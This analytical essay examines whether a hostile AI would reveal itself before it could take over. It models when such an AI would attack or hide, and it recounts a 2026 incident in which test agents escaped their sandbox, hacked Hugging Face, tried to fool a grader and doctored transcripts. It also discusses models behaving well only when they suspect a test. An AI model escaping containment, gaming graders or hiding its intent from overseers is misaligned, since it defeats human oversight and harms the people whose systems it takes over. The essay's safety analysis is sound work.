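So far the AI gets nothing from peace. Suppose instead that humans offer it an arrangement worth c, perhaps computing time, property or help with some of its aims, and that they honour the offer even if they replace it. If c is 0.2 and h is 0.95, an AI that accepts has a 95% chance of being replaced but still receives what it was offered, which contributes 0.19. It also has a 5% chance of surviving until it is stronger, when it attacks because an attack is then worth 0.5 and peace is worth 0.2. This contributes another 0.025. Accepting is therefore worth 0.215, compared with 0.05 for attacking now.

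The offer stops the AI from attacking while it is weak, but c would have to exceed 0.5 to stop it from attacking later, when it is strong. If c is much smaller, the AI cooperates sincerely enough while it is weak and attacks people once it is strong, with no need for a long-planned deception.

Peace offers may still be worth making. They prevent some attacks, and if h is high, most of the systems that accept will never reach the later stage. But people who make them should expect fewer warnings, and shouldn't treat the resulting calm as proof that the arrangement will last.

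It also matters that humans promise to pay a system even if it is replaced. If they pay only the systems that survive, then with h at 0.95 even an offer worth as much as complete victory has an expected value of 0.05, which is no better than attacking now. To discourage desperate attacks, a developer would have to make promises about what happens to old models, and the models would have to believe them.

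### Rising and declining powers

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. War destroys things, so there is normally some division of territory or wealth that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to agree on one partly because they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain, particularly when one of them is about to become stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) restates Fearon's model of preventive war and shows that the same mechanism explains several other kinds of conflict.

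The declining state could attack today while it still has the advantage. To prevent this, the rising state has to offer it at least as much as it would expect to win by fighting. Part of that offer is promises about the future, which the rising state can break once it is stronger. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, no believable offer is good enough, and the declining state attacks.

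In the simplest case, fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

We can apply this formula to the AI's numbers above, with humanity as the declining power and a war that destroys a fifth of everything. If humans fight now, they win with a probability of 0.95 and keep 0.8 of the total, which is worth 0.76. If they let the AI's chance of winning rise from 0.05 to 0.5, they will have to concede 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to keep it peaceful, which leaves them 0.60. Since 0.76 is more than 0.60, they should fight now. With these losses, any increase of more than 25 percentage points in the AI's chance of winning leads to war, and here the increase is 45.

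In the standard theory, the rising side keeps the peace and the declining side attacks. If the AI is rising, it should wait, and people should shut it down while they can, which would usually do far less harm than a war. But in this version of Powell's model, both sides know that they are rivals and how strong each of them is. People who didn't know that an AI was hostile would have no reason to strike first, so a rising AI has good reason to hide.

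An AI facing replacement is in the opposite position, because it is the declining power. To keep it from attacking, its developers would have to make promises that they could later break. AI in general may be rising while each particular model is declining, so the same theory can support waiting if all AIs are treated as one side that grows stronger over time, or an early attack if a single model has its own goals and little time left.

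The theory also fits some important wars poorly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that Fearon's and Powell's models predict peaceful behaviour from rising states, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. A rising state may be less willing to wait if its rivals can stop its rise, as Japan feared in 1941 under an oil embargo. An AI might have a similar fear, because humans control the chips and electricity it would need to become stronger.

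States also fight because they disagree about who would win. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between humans and AIs, because AIs' capabilities are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. A weak AI could therefore start a war that it wrongly expected to win, which would give humans a warning.

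One reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that he treats humans and AIs as two united parties. Goldstein replied that one AI, or several acting together, would only have to be strong enough to compete with states. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of war, but whether the AIs are united still matters for warnings, because a single AI that broke with the others could expose them.

Fearon also found a case in which nobody fights. Each concession makes the other side slightly stronger, as when a state gives up territory a little at a time, and the balance of power never shifts suddenly. As Powell describes the model, the rising side always asks for as much as the declining side will give up without a war, and the declining side keeps agreeing. This resembles Christiano's story of people handing over the economy to AI systems bit by bit. Neither involves an early attack, so the question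 of whether an AI would attack while weak doesn't apply to that kind of catastrophe.

### One system or many

If many AIs each have a small chance of attacking early, the chance that at least one does depends heavily on whether they decide independently. Suppose there are 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of making an early attack. If they decide independently, the chance that none attacks is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. If all 100 are copies that decide alike, that chance stays near 1%. With ten independent groups of ten such copies, it is a little under 10%.

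The expected number of attacks is one in every case. Independent systems tend to attack alone, and people can probably defeat a lone attack and learn from it. Usually none of the identical copies attack, but very occasionally all 100 attack at once.

Shared errors have a similar effect in titotal's simulation. When the thousand AIs make independent mistakes, the first attack comes after about three and a half years on average. If nine-tenths of the variance in their estimates comes from a mistake they all share, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the average rises to about eight years. The first attack comes later because similar AIs provide fewer chances for one of them to blunder.

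Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects future AIs to be very similar to one another. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he reasons that training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies, and most other organisations will buy or license it rather than train their own. Those that do train their own will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass on the same faults. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

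Hubinger concludes from this that people are unlikely to get a warning shot from a deceptive AI. The first advanced system might be deceptive without its developers noticing. Its copies could then wait and turn against people together, and people couldn't reverse it. The copies would also lose less by being replaced, because the next system would probably have similar goals. This corresponds to r above zero in the model, where a small r was enough to make the AI wait.

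One commenter on Hubinger's post expected AIs to share the same algorithms but thought that additional training for different jobs could give them different goals. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, such training mostly determines which task it does and leaves its deeper goals unchanged. The commenter also noted that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even exact copies might quarrel if each one cared about what happened to itself. I find this persuasive against the strongest version of the argument, in which the copies act as one, but less persuasive against the weaker claim that similar systems will make similar mistakes.

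The critic also listed ways a warning could come even if all the systems were alike. They might all be incompetent and get caught, or researchers might convincingly demonstrate the deception. Similarity would mainly rule out a warning that came from one AI exposing another. Hubinger agreed that similarity would make little difference to what researchers find in the laboratory, though he wouldn't call most of those findings warning shots.

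Another commenter thought that Hubinger's conclusion didn't depend on identical systems or a sudden jump in capability. Taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you could take over are different abilities. If all three improve smoothly but the ability to take over comes last, the first attempt should succeed, because the AIs will already be good enough at judging their chances to avoid a hopeless one. Mutineers on a ship can behave like this, keeping quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one.

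### What present systems suggest

Both arguments rest on assumptions that people can partly check. The argument that a hostile AI would attack while weak assumes that some systems are willing to do harm before they can judge whether they will get away with it. The argument that it would wait assumes that some systems have lasting goals, know when people are watching, and can restrain themselves for a long time.

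There is good evidence that weaker systems misbehave openly. Years ago, a robot hand learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. More recent examples include the laboratory deceptions Tkeshelashvili described and the break-in at Hugging Face by agents far too weak to defeat humanity.

None of this shows that a hostile AI would attack too soon. A system with no ambition to take power has no reason to wait, so its recklessness is little evidence of how an ambitious one would behave. The record is also skewed, because people mostly learn about the systems that failed to hide and would not know about any patient ones.

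titotal's evidence that AIs misjudge their own abilities has aged less well, since it came from the chatbots of 2023, which confidently made up facts and references. Newer systems are far more capable. But being right about mathematics, where a system can often check its answer, is a long way from knowing how several governments would respond to an attack. An AI would have no past takeovers to learn from. This remains the best reason to expect misjudgements even from very capable systems.

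The case that a hostile AI would wait also has gaps. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that a model will probably learn what its trainers want before it acquires long-term goals, which are much harder to train. It would then have no hidden aim to protect during training. This argument is plausible for a model that mainly predicts text, but weaker for agents that developers train on long tasks, because those tasks reward planning ahead. Companies want AI that can run long projects.

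If Wheaton is right, there may be fewer hostile AIs that are willing to wait, and any trouble will tend to come from systems that want something soon. Such systems have less reason to seek lasting power but also less reason to hold back, so small, visible misconduct would be more likely and a treacherous turn less likely.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for early misbehaviour than for an early takeover attempt. One of Hubinger's critics gave rough odds for both, assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can deliberately do the damage in question. He put the chance of a minor deception that does some real harm at 95%, of something like embezzlement at 90%, and of a major crime, such as an AI secretly planning to blow up a building, at 60%. He put the chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world at 20%, mostly because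 he couldn't rule it out.

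## Would the attack be noticed and recognised for what it is?

Hubinger's critic may be right that AI systems will commit minor crimes long before one tries to take over the world. Those crimes can warn people only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to an AI, and judges whether the AI was hostile.

To notice an attack, people need records of what their computers are doing, and someone has to check them in time. A stealthy attack may leave few traces, but staff can also miss an attack that triggers many alerts if they already get more than they can read.

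Tracing an attack is harder because several organisations usually each hold part of the evidence. Attackers tend to work through other people's computers, so the trail from the victim often leads to a bystander. Even when the attacker is plainly an AI, it might be acting on orders from a criminal or a government.

Judging whether the AI was hostile requires evidence of what it was trying to do, such as its messages and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind an AI's misbehaviour and how they arose from its training. The developer normally holds the evidence and may not want to share it, and the AI may have tampered with it.

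The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave people a chance to do all three.

### The attack, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent (a copy of a model that works on its own using tools) a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities. It meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found flaws in a shared software server that let them exchange messages and reach the internet.

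The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

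Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this | about −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents taking a test and let the test continue | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared server, and starts repairs | −6 |
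| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the METR team publish their investigations | 46 |

Hugging Face took about two days to notice the break-in and stop it. Tracing it to OpenAI took another seven days, and a careful public account of why the agents did it took another 37, about four-fifths of the 46-day total. That somewhat overstates the delay, since OpenAI had already revealed some of the details at a security conference in early August.

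### Alerts that nobody acted on

Hugging Face used language models to sift its security alerts, and they connected the signals that exposed the attack. But the break-in began on a Saturday. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the system failed to get staff's attention, and nobody had followed up on the many attempts the company's defences had blocked over several days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

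The agents weren't subtle. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions they took over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Most achieved nothing. The successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones, the company explained in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which skybrian excerpted.

OpenAI had earlier and better chances to recognise the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, after the alert on 27 June, responders found agents taking ExploitGym were using the shared server as a message board and to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. So two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had noticed the activity and traced it to its own AI, but judged it unimportant.

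A week later the agents produced so much traffic that they crashed the server. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The leaders of the response hadn't understood what the first message board meant, although another team at the company had seen agents using one in May. The response resembles Gwern's prediction that people will patch the flaw and move on.

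### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face recognised quite quickly that it was dealing with an AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the company shut the agents out, described an autonomous system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable one without such rules.

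Both suggestions assume that a human attacker used the model. Anyone who read the disclosure that week would reasonably have taken the attack for misuse, and might have called for limits on downloadable models or closer checks on who uses commercial ones. Neither measure would have stopped a company's own test from going wrong.

OpenAI also read the disclosure, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were working their way into its own research network.

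The agents set off an alert there on 19 July, and at first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

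OpenAI found the link partly by luck. The alert that made it look came from the agents' activity against OpenAI itself, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the link. Hugging Face's own clues would probably have led it to OpenAI eventually, but a more careful attacker would not have left the name of a server behind. The match also required a developer that kept records and was willing to compare them with the victim's, and an AI running on stolen computers would have no such developer.

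The attacker's identity strongly affects what people think an attack means. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done it (*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). For five days in July, the public knew that an AI had attacked Hugging Face but not whose AI it was. If the target had been a power grid or a defence ministry, a government might have blamed the wrong country in that time.

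### What the agents wanted

When OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July, it said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to steal the solutions. Hugging Face came to the same view in its technical timeline.

Wijk and colleagues found a stranger motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so most of them didn't need to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed a grader would read their transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote) to check that they had used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this grader worked, so that they could fool it.

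The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have handed in the answers they had calculated and received full marks before the attack began.

The evidence for this motive is good but rough. The investigators had AI models sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Learning about the grader was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other attempts was the main motive for roughly 30%. The investigators had little time to check the sorting, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

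Either way, the agents were cheating on a test, which is strong evidence that the attack was not an attempt to seize power for its own sake. What they took also fits this explanation, since the only customer content they opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

However, the motive is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI can be hostile whatever its motive. These agents were hostile in a small way, since they took control of other people's computers knowing they weren't allowed to. One of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In the sample of 100, 66 also had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or computing infrastructure for the group to share, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. Access to computers is useful for almost any goal, and a goal as ordinary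 as a test score was enough to make hundreds of agents seek it.

Nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted to rule anyone or hold on to what they had taken once the test ended. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI with larger ambitions would strike too soon.

### Three readings of the same facts

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, AI systems were cheating in smaller ways, such as a single agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. Cotra feels that the July attack was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She also doubts that people will get another warning this clear.

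"More than halfway" is an impression that nobody has a scale to check. Cotra claims more specifically that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this operation could later grow into control of the company. This forecast is still frightening, but people can check it much sooner.

Others see the attack as an engineering failure. In SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a security analyst calls it a classic containment failure that used ordinary techniques, with only the autonomy being new. OpenAI's figures support much of this. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had in effect given very persistent agents an impossible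 job and plenty of time. It also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

Someone who holds this view would remove the impossible tasks, isolate the test computers properly and stop rewarding cheats. Those repairs are sensible, but they don't make the attack any less of a warning, because people often discover that a technology is dangerous through engineering failures. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing, so one company's carelessness seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

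The SANS analyst also advised readers to treat the announcement as marketing until someone independent confirmed it, because an AI company that says its model escaped and hacked a partner is also advertising how capable the model is. That was fair advice in July, but there is now much less reason to suspect a publicity story. Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI admitted anything, outsiders have read the transcripts, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

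Some suspicion of OpenAI's account is still reasonable, because the company set the terms of the outside investigation. It limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and it could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong were still unhappy. One complained that the team could not examine how the agents later took over parts of OpenAI's own systems, or ask what else the agents would have been willing to do.

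The attack counts as a warning shot, and the disagreement is about what it warns of. It is very strong evidence that companies test powerful agents carelessly. It is also fairly strong evidence that such agents will take control of other people's systems when that seems useful. This tendency matters more for the question of hostile AI, because better-built test computers would only hide it.

### Would a hostile AI have looked any different?

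The agents collected credentials, gained administrators' powers, spread from one group of computers to another and entered Hugging Face's private network. An AI that wanted somewhere to run copies of itself could begin in exactly the same way, and its attack would have looked much the same to Hugging Face. The main outward clue to the agents' motive was which files they opened, and Hugging Face could make sense of that clue only once it knew the agents had been taking a test.

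The difference was that the agents discussed their plans openly, so the investigators could read why they were attacking. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' collection were also interested in altering their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in making it look as if they had run a different command. But all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents wanted the technique to fool the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings for Redwood Research, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent attached a misleading description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code.

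The agents did not alter their written reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could also have read it. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much sneakier if they had been worried about human investigators.

A hostile AI might well worry that investigators would read its notes, so it could leave out anything incriminating or write about test scores instead. Since July 2026, it has been well known that an AI might break into other people's computers for the fairly harmless reason that it wants a better test score. Investigators who found notes about a grader might accept that explanation too easily. The evidence about motive is convincing in this case because the agents made so little effort to hide their motives from people. The same kind of evidence would be much weaker if it came from a system that tried to hide its motives.

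### Why tests may not supply the missing warning

Developers can also test their models in the laboratory before any attack. But a test reveals a hostile model only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and it may behave differently if it suspects a test.

Suppose that a hostile model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it never suspected a test, 100 test scenarios would almost certainly catch it. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, it misbehaves in only 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of scenarios, and 100 scenarios have about a 33% chance of catching it at least once. Running 1,000 scenarios would raise the chance to about 98%, if the results are independent. But the developers would then see only a handful of bad results among a thousand, and might dismiss them as chance.

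These numbers are invented, and a real model might not behave like this. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Even if a model suspected every test, we would need to know how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use before concluding that it can tell tests from real work. If it suspects a test almost as often in ordinary use, a hostile version would have reason to behave well there too.

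OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test, and this made them behave worse. They spent days trying to get round a grader that didn't exist. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a test works to get a better score. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so the agents had no reason to think that good behaviour would raise their scores. In a test of good behaviour, the same habit would lead a model to behave well while it thought someone was grading it, so its good results would be weak evidence of how it acts at other times.

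### The reconstruction

Investigators did work out what happened in July, which is the best reply to all these doubts. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its records in hours rather than the usual days. It had to use a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack code. The company decoded most of the commands the agents had encrypted and recovered some of their logs from an outside computer they had used as a base. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, estimate that they obtained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

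A real attack can reveal hostility that tests miss. A model can behave well in every test, but it can't take over a company's servers without leaving traces, some of them on machines it doesn't control.

But the investigators also depended heavily on AI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and didn't have time to read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. For example, its account of the malicious code change didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

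People without access to the transcripts were much less able to tell what had happened. Cotra knew the subject well and had read OpenAI's announcement before she joined the investigation, but she still assumed that a few agents had broken out, separately or as one team, and that they wanted the answers to their tasks. She was wrong about how many agents took part, how they communicated and what they wanted, and she found out only because OpenAI agreed to show the records to outsiders.

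## Would there be enough time to respond?

Outsiders took about six weeks to establish why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. That delay did little harm, because the agents were far too weak to threaten a government. The speed argument is that a similar delay could do serious harm when AI is much closer to being able to win.

According to this argument, the warning would come too late even if weak AIs attacked first and people noticed and correctly concluded that the AIs were hostile. Companies would keep building stronger systems while governments discussed what to do, and one of those systems would reach decisive capability before any law or treaty took effect.

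Some well-informed people think an AI catastrophe could happen very soon. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra expects that if AI systems go through a cycle of improving AI, the resulting systems could quickly invent new weapons and easily overpower humanity. But according to Mother Jones, even people who worry about such risks mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

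The argument depends on whether AI gets from a failed attack to a successful one before people can respond, not on those dates.

### Calculating the warning window

Suppose the relevant capability doubles every d months. Let K be the ratio of decisive capability to the level at which people first notice attacks. Capability has to double log₂(K) times to get from one level to the other, so the warning window is

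W = d × log₂(K).

If K is 16, for example, that takes four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). A warning is usable only if W is longer than the response time, R, which is the time from detecting an attack to carrying out the response.

The table compares a law that takes 18 months to pass and put into effect with an emergency order that takes two months.

| K | Doubling time d | Window W | Two-month order | 18-month law |
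|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 months | 16 months | 14 months to spare | 2 months late |
| 16 | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months to spare | 10 months late |
| 2 | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months to spare | 14 months late |
| 2 | 2 months | 2 months | No time to spare | 16 months late |

In every case, the law comes too late. Ukraine, by comparison, had eight years between Russia's first attack and the full invasion, six times the longest window in the table.

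The table overstates how well both responses do, because it leaves out the time needed for detection and attribution. If those take 46 days, as the careful account of the Hugging Face attack did, the order needs about three and a half months in total. When K is 2, the order is then only two weeks early if d is 4, and six weeks late if d is 2.

A response arrives in time only if K is more than 2 to the power of R/d. With a doubling time of four months, the 18-month law works only if the first attacker is at least 23 times less capable than a system that could win. With a doubling time of two months, the first attacker has to be more than 512 times less capable. For the two-month order, shortening the doubling time from four months to two raises the required ratio only from 1.4 to 2. Faster progress therefore raises the required ratio far more for slow responses than for quick ones.

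Nobody knows what K is, because nobody has seen a system with decisive capability. If a patient AI waits until it is nearly strong enough, K is close to 1 and there is almost no time to respond. Better monitoring makes K larger. If people catch attacks by systems half as capable as the ones they would otherwise have noticed, K doubles, and they gain four months at the slower pace or two at the faster one.

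Suppose the number of doublings is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight. If the doubling time is four months and the 46 days are included, the law has a 39% chance of being in time and the order has an 89% chance. If the doubling time is two months, the law has no chance and the order still has a 78% chance. The range is invented, but the order would do better than the law under any other range too, because it takes less time.

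### Jumps and hidden progress

The formula assumes steady growth, but growth may speed up or jump. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, four doublings take just under 12 months instead of 16. A sudden advance could shorten the time even more: a new training method that quadrupled capability at once would eliminate two doublings, or eight of the 16 months.

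The pace of AI progress has changed before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress on a particular skill can be more sudden. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

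Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. If an attack comes from a public model and an unreleased one is already twice as capable, the window to respond is one doubling shorter by the time anyone notices the attack. In July most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, so outsiders saw something close to OpenAI's best. An attack by an old public model would be more misleading about how capable the strongest models are.

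### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of pace is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an AI will succeed half the time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI can work by itself. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

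METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can finish had doubled about every 197 days over the whole period measured, and about every 131 days for models since 2023. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with new results for public models. Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

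With K at 16, those three doubling times give windows of about 26, 17 and 14 months. A law that takes 18 months would be in time at the long-run pace but late at either of the more recent ones.

Two weeks earlier, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the results quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

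METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the current speed-up. But METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, CNA reports in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. So AI has made Anthropic's researchers faster but has not yet replaced them.

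If the doubling time d was four months, and twice the speed halves it, d is now two months. The window for K = 16 then shrinks from 16 months to eight. The window would be about 12 months at METR's lower speed figure of 1.3, and a little over five months at its upper figure of 3.

The two-month figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. According to Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. Some Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster,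 but METR considered this very weak evidence.

Outsiders also can't check most of the case, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His argument is reasonable, but without that evidence governments have to rely on METR's judgement about how long they have to respond.

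Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. A doubling time of around four months therefore fits the public evidence best, but two months is a serious possibility that people planning a response should allow for.

### Why a benchmark is a poor measure of power

All these doubling times describe scores on tests, mostly of software work. The d in the formula should describe an AI's ability to defeat organised human resistance, which would involve hacking, persuasion, planning, manufacturing and perhaps fighting. Nobody has measured how quickly that ability doubles, or even settled on a unit for it.

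Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like temperature, where every degree is an equal increase. One more point on a benchmark might reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. If he is right, we can rank models but can't say that one is 16 times as capable as another, and no one could measure K by testing. The formula still shows how the window changes when progress speeds up or attacks are discovered earlier, but a government can't use it to get a figure such as 14 months.

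METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually check the result. The human times come from people new to the task, so someone who knew the project well might finish a "two-hour" task sooner. In the November update, METR tried some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A hostile AI would need this kind of judgement to predict how several governments would react to it.

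Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that extrapolating METR's measurements greatly overestimates the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete.

This is good evidence that dangerous AI is further away than the benchmarks suggest, but that alone doesn't make the window longer. If real ability always trails the benchmarks by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, the first noticeable attack and decisive capability both come 20 months later, and the time between them stays the same. The window gets longer only if real ability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Naam thinks it is, because the gap widened between June and October.

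Other figures in the same data are less comforting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents could do at a given, fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is slower than the benchmarks may imply, but if K is 16, or four doublings, the window would still be less than 28 months at that rate.

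### Factories, power stations and weapons

The most common reply to the speed argument is that someone still has to build and deploy whatever an AI invents, as Ash pointed out in the 2023 forecasting study. Factories, power stations and weapons can take years to build, and more intelligence doesn't greatly speed up physical processes such as concrete setting.

If an AI needed two years of construction after it became clever enough to win, and people could see the building sites and stop the work, they would have two extra years to respond. This argument is strong for a robot army but much weaker for an attack that uses what people have already built. The July agents did not build any data centres, because they could steal the credentials for other people's. The argument is also weak for a new virus, the weapon that worried Blake. And in Christiano's story of gradual handover, people would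 build the factories themselves and be pleased with the results.

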